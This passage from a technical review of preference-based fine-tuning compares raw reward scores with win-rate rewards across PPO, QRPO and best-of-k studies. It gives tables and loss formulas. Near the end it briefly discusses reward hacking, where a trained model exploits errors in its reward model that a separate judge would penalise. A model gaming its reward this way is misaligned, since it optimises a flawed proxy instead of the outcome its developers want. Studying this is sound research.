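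The win probabilities in training came from a Bradley–Terry reward model, a learned judge that reads both responses, or the exact judge used in the evaluation. The reward was the win probability p, its logarithm or its logit. With the Bradley–Terry model, using the logit amounts to training on raw rewards. The three sources, three rewards, two data sets and four values of β gave 72 combinations, all trained with PPO.

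At β = 0.1, with a Bradley–Terry reward model on OpenAssistant, training on the raw reward gave a win rate of 66.7%, compared with 54.3% for training on the win probability. The order reversed at the same β with the exact judge on the dialogue data, where the win probability gave 68.4% and the raw reward 50.3%.

A fairer comparison uses each reward's best result across the four values of β. The table gives these win rates in percent.

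| Data | Source of probabilities | p | log p | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Bradley–Terry reward model | 69.9 | 49.5 | 70.5 |
| Dialogue | Learned judge | 69.9 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Dialogue | Exact judge | 68.4 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| OpenAssistant | Bradley–Terry reward model | 62.0 | 63.1 | 66.7 |
| OpenAssistant | Learned judge | 64.9 | 62.0 | 65.1 |
| OpenAssistant | Exact judge | 66.7 | 60.2 | 53.7 |

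No reward is best in every row, as Zhang and Ranganath conclude. But the win probability is the most consistent when β is well chosen, with a lowest result of 62.0%, compared with 53.7% for the logit and 49.5% for the logarithm. In the two Bradley–Terry rows, raw rewards were slightly better on the dialogue data and clearly better on OpenAssistant.

The number of comparison samples may explain why. Zhang and Ranganath compared each response with just one response from the original model. At the start of training, both come from the same model, so the quality of this opponent affects the reward as much as the quality of the response. A mediocre response can get a high reward because its opponent happened to be bad. With 100 opponents, this random variation would be a tenth as large.

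Raw rewards avoid noise from the opponent because the researchers left out the opponent's score. With a judge that compares responses directly, the logit still depends on the opponent, which adds noise, and it becomes very large for near-certain wins. The noise and extreme values together could explain why the logit performed poorly with the exact judge.

Some of the training runs clearly failed. In one, the reward was the exact judge's win probability and β was 1, but the trained model won only 45.1% of comparisons with its starting point. Without training, the starting model would have had a 50% win rate and no KL penalty. Reward hacking can't be the reason, because the same judge supplied the reward and measured the result.

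The results also changed erratically with β. With the learned judge on the dialogue data, the logit gave win rates of 69%, 42%, 49% and 69% as β rose from 0.001 to 1. The value 69.94% appears in three settings with the same margin of error. The models may have collapsed to the same few answers, or someone may have copied a number by mistake.

Across all the runs, those with lower training loss tended to have higher win rates, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance about once in 12,000 cases. The researchers found no significant effect from the choice of function, the source of the probabilities or the value of β. They conclude that successful optimisation matters more than the choice of objective and recommend training with several random seeds.

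However, their tests combine all the settings. If the logit does well with a Bradley–Terry model and badly with the exact judge, as in the table, the two effects can cancel out. The choice of objective could therefore matter more than the tests suggest.

### Regression on single responses

Win rates also make a different kind of training possible. Methods that learn from stored responses usually need pairs to cancel the unknown normalising constant Z, but with hard win rates Z is known. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre use this in Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which gives each response its own target:

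loss = [u − β × log Z − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]².

At β = 0.1, β × log Z is 0.77, so a response with a win rate of 0.95 has a target of 0.18. To reach it, the trained model must make the response six times as likely as it is under the reference model. A response with a win rate of 0.90 should become 3.7 times as likely. If these two responses formed a DPO pair, the second would be the rejected one, even though it is better than most of the reference model's responses.

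The researchers trained versions of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B on two chat data sets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback, and also trained Llama to solve programming problems from LeetCode. They compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length. REBEL uses the same kind of squared loss on pairs as CaPO, but its targets are differences in raw scores. Each method had the same tuning budget of 225 trained models.

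The chat results below are length-corrected win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a fixed strong model. The last row shows the average percentage of tests passed.

| Task | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
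| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO outperformed REBEL on every task by 3.7 to 10.3 points. But REBEL uses raw scores and pairs, while QRPO uses win rates and single responses, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. A version of REBEL trained on win-rate differences would separate the two effects. Using raw scores in QRPO is not practical because Z would again be unknown.

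Without the length correction, the Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of comparisons instead of 49.8%, which suggests that many of its wins came from longer answers. In an analysis of the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, the researchers found less bias toward long answers with QRPO and REBEL than with DPO and SimPO. Since REBEL uses raw scores, this benefit can't come from converting scores to win rates. The researchers attribute it to training on the scores directly instead of reducing them to a winner and a loser.

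QRPO also needed few comparison samples. The best models used one stored response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one stored response, the estimated win rate can only be 0 or 1, so the reward depends only on whether the training response scored at least as high as that sample.

Z is then no longer exact, because the formula assumes evenly spread win rates. For a stored response of median quality at β = 0.1, β × log Z should be 0.93, not 0.77. Small values of β also make the targets very uneven. At β = 0.003, which the researchers tested, the initial push away from a response with a reward of 0 is 56 times as strong as the push toward one with a reward of 1.

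Storing more responses helped when the training responses came from the reference model. It made little difference on Magpie-Air, whose training responses came from a stronger model and already beat most of the stored ones.

Preliminary experiments with QRPO also support Zhang and Ranganath's point about optimisation. Using log u instead of u as the reward slightly reduced performance, although the two should lead to almost the same model when β is small.

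### Effects on the range of outputs

Reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but reduces the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. Researchers call this sharpening. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, by Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, shows that training on plain win rates also causes it.

Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, was trained to write code. Each program's score was the share of tests it passed, which was then converted to a hard win rate. On difficult problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, training on the plain win rate usually improved single-attempt results the most. The advantage shrank with more attempts, and the original model eventually caught up.

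The researchers then trained for the highest win rate among k attempts instead of the average. With k = 2 or k = 4, the models improved slightly less when given a single attempt but did better when given many. This happened with both GRPO and A*PO, which needs only one new response per prompt.

The formula for the best model shows the trade-off. The table compares two rewards at the same KL divergence (0.40 nats), assuming continuous scores.

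| | Plain win rate, β = 0.28 | Best of four, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate of one output | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Average win rate of the best of four outputs | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Change in probability of the worst outputs | × 0.11 | × 0.51 |
| Change in probability of the best outputs | × 3.6 | × 10.5 |

Training for the best of four makes the top outputs much more common but only about halves the probability of the worst ones, because a bad attempt does little harm when three others can make up for it. If β stayed at 0.1 for both rewards, the plain win rate would move the model 1.30 nats, more than three times as far as the best-of-four reward would, so part of the difference between the trained models could come from how far each one moved.

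The code experiments compare only different win-rate rewards, so they don't show that win rates cause more sharpening than raw scores. In the same study, models trained on mathematics with plain 0-or-1 rewards also lost much of their advantage when given more attempts. Sharpening therefore seems to be a general effect of training for single attempts.

The study's way of counting ties may make the plain win rate look worse. As in the earlier example of right-or-wrong answers, counting ties as full wins puts a correct answer 0.9 ahead of a wrong one on a prompt that the reference model solves 90% of the time, but only 0.1 ahead on one it solves 10% of the time. With the best-of-four reward at β = 0.1, the gaps are 0.30 and 0.18. Some of the improvement with k = 4 may therefore come from correcting this imbalance. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GRPO showed the same pattern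 even though its standardisation removes the imbalance when only two scores are possible.

### Why the results differ

Three of the studies compared raw scores with win rates using PPO, but they differ in several other ways.

| Study | Comparison responses | Judge in the evaluation | Result for win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balashankar and colleagues | 100, stored | Larger reward model trained on the same data sets | Better on two tasks, equal on one |
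| Zhang and Ranganath | 1, newly generated | The judge that labelled the training data | Mixed |
| Fu and colleagues | Several | Separate AI judge | Much better |

The most obvious difference is the number of comparison responses. Using a single one adds a lot of noise to the win rate but none to the raw score, so Zhang and Ranganath's design puts win rates at a disadvantage. But noise can't be the only factor, because on the dialogue data win rates and raw scores gave nearly equal results even with one comparison response. QRPO also did well with one stored response, although it uses regression instead of reinforcement learning.

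The studies also differ in how much reward hacking they allow. In Zhang and Ranganath's study, the final judge had created the training labels, so the reward model could be wrong about the judge's preferences only where it had failed to learn them. In the other two studies, the reward model and the final judge were more independent, so raw-score training could exploit errors in the reward model that the judge would then penalise. If win rates help mainly by limiting the damage from such errors, they should help less when the reward model is more accurate.

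The optimiser seems to matter as well. Fu and colleagues found a smaller difference between the rewards with GRPO than with PPO, and Balashankar and colleagues found that GRPO with raw scores did about as well as PPO with win rates. GRPO already adjusts scores within each prompt, which leaves less for the conversion to win rates to fix. This fits the results for FLUX.1-dev, which was also trained with GRPO and gained less than one point on the benchmarks from the conversion. But PPO can also work well with raw scores, which gave Zhang and Ranganath some of their best results.

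How well the Bradley–Terry model fits the data may explain some of the remaining variation. OpenAssistant ranks all the responses to a prompt in a single order, which suits a model that gives each response one score. On that dataset, the Bradley–Terry reward model predicted the judge's choices more accurately than the learned judge did (82.8% vs. 80.5%), and raw rewards had their clearest advantage. On the dialogue data, the learned judge was more accurate (85.2% vs. 81.4%), and the advantage of raw rewards almost disappeared.

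This can't explain all of the disagreement either, because Balashankar and colleagues used Anthropic's dialogue data with a Bradley–Terry reward model and found that win rates did better. Their study used 100 opponents instead of one, a different language model and a different judge. Repeating Zhang and Ranganath's experiment with 100 stored responses, and comparing the models at equal KL divergence, would show how much of the disagreement comes from using a single opponent.
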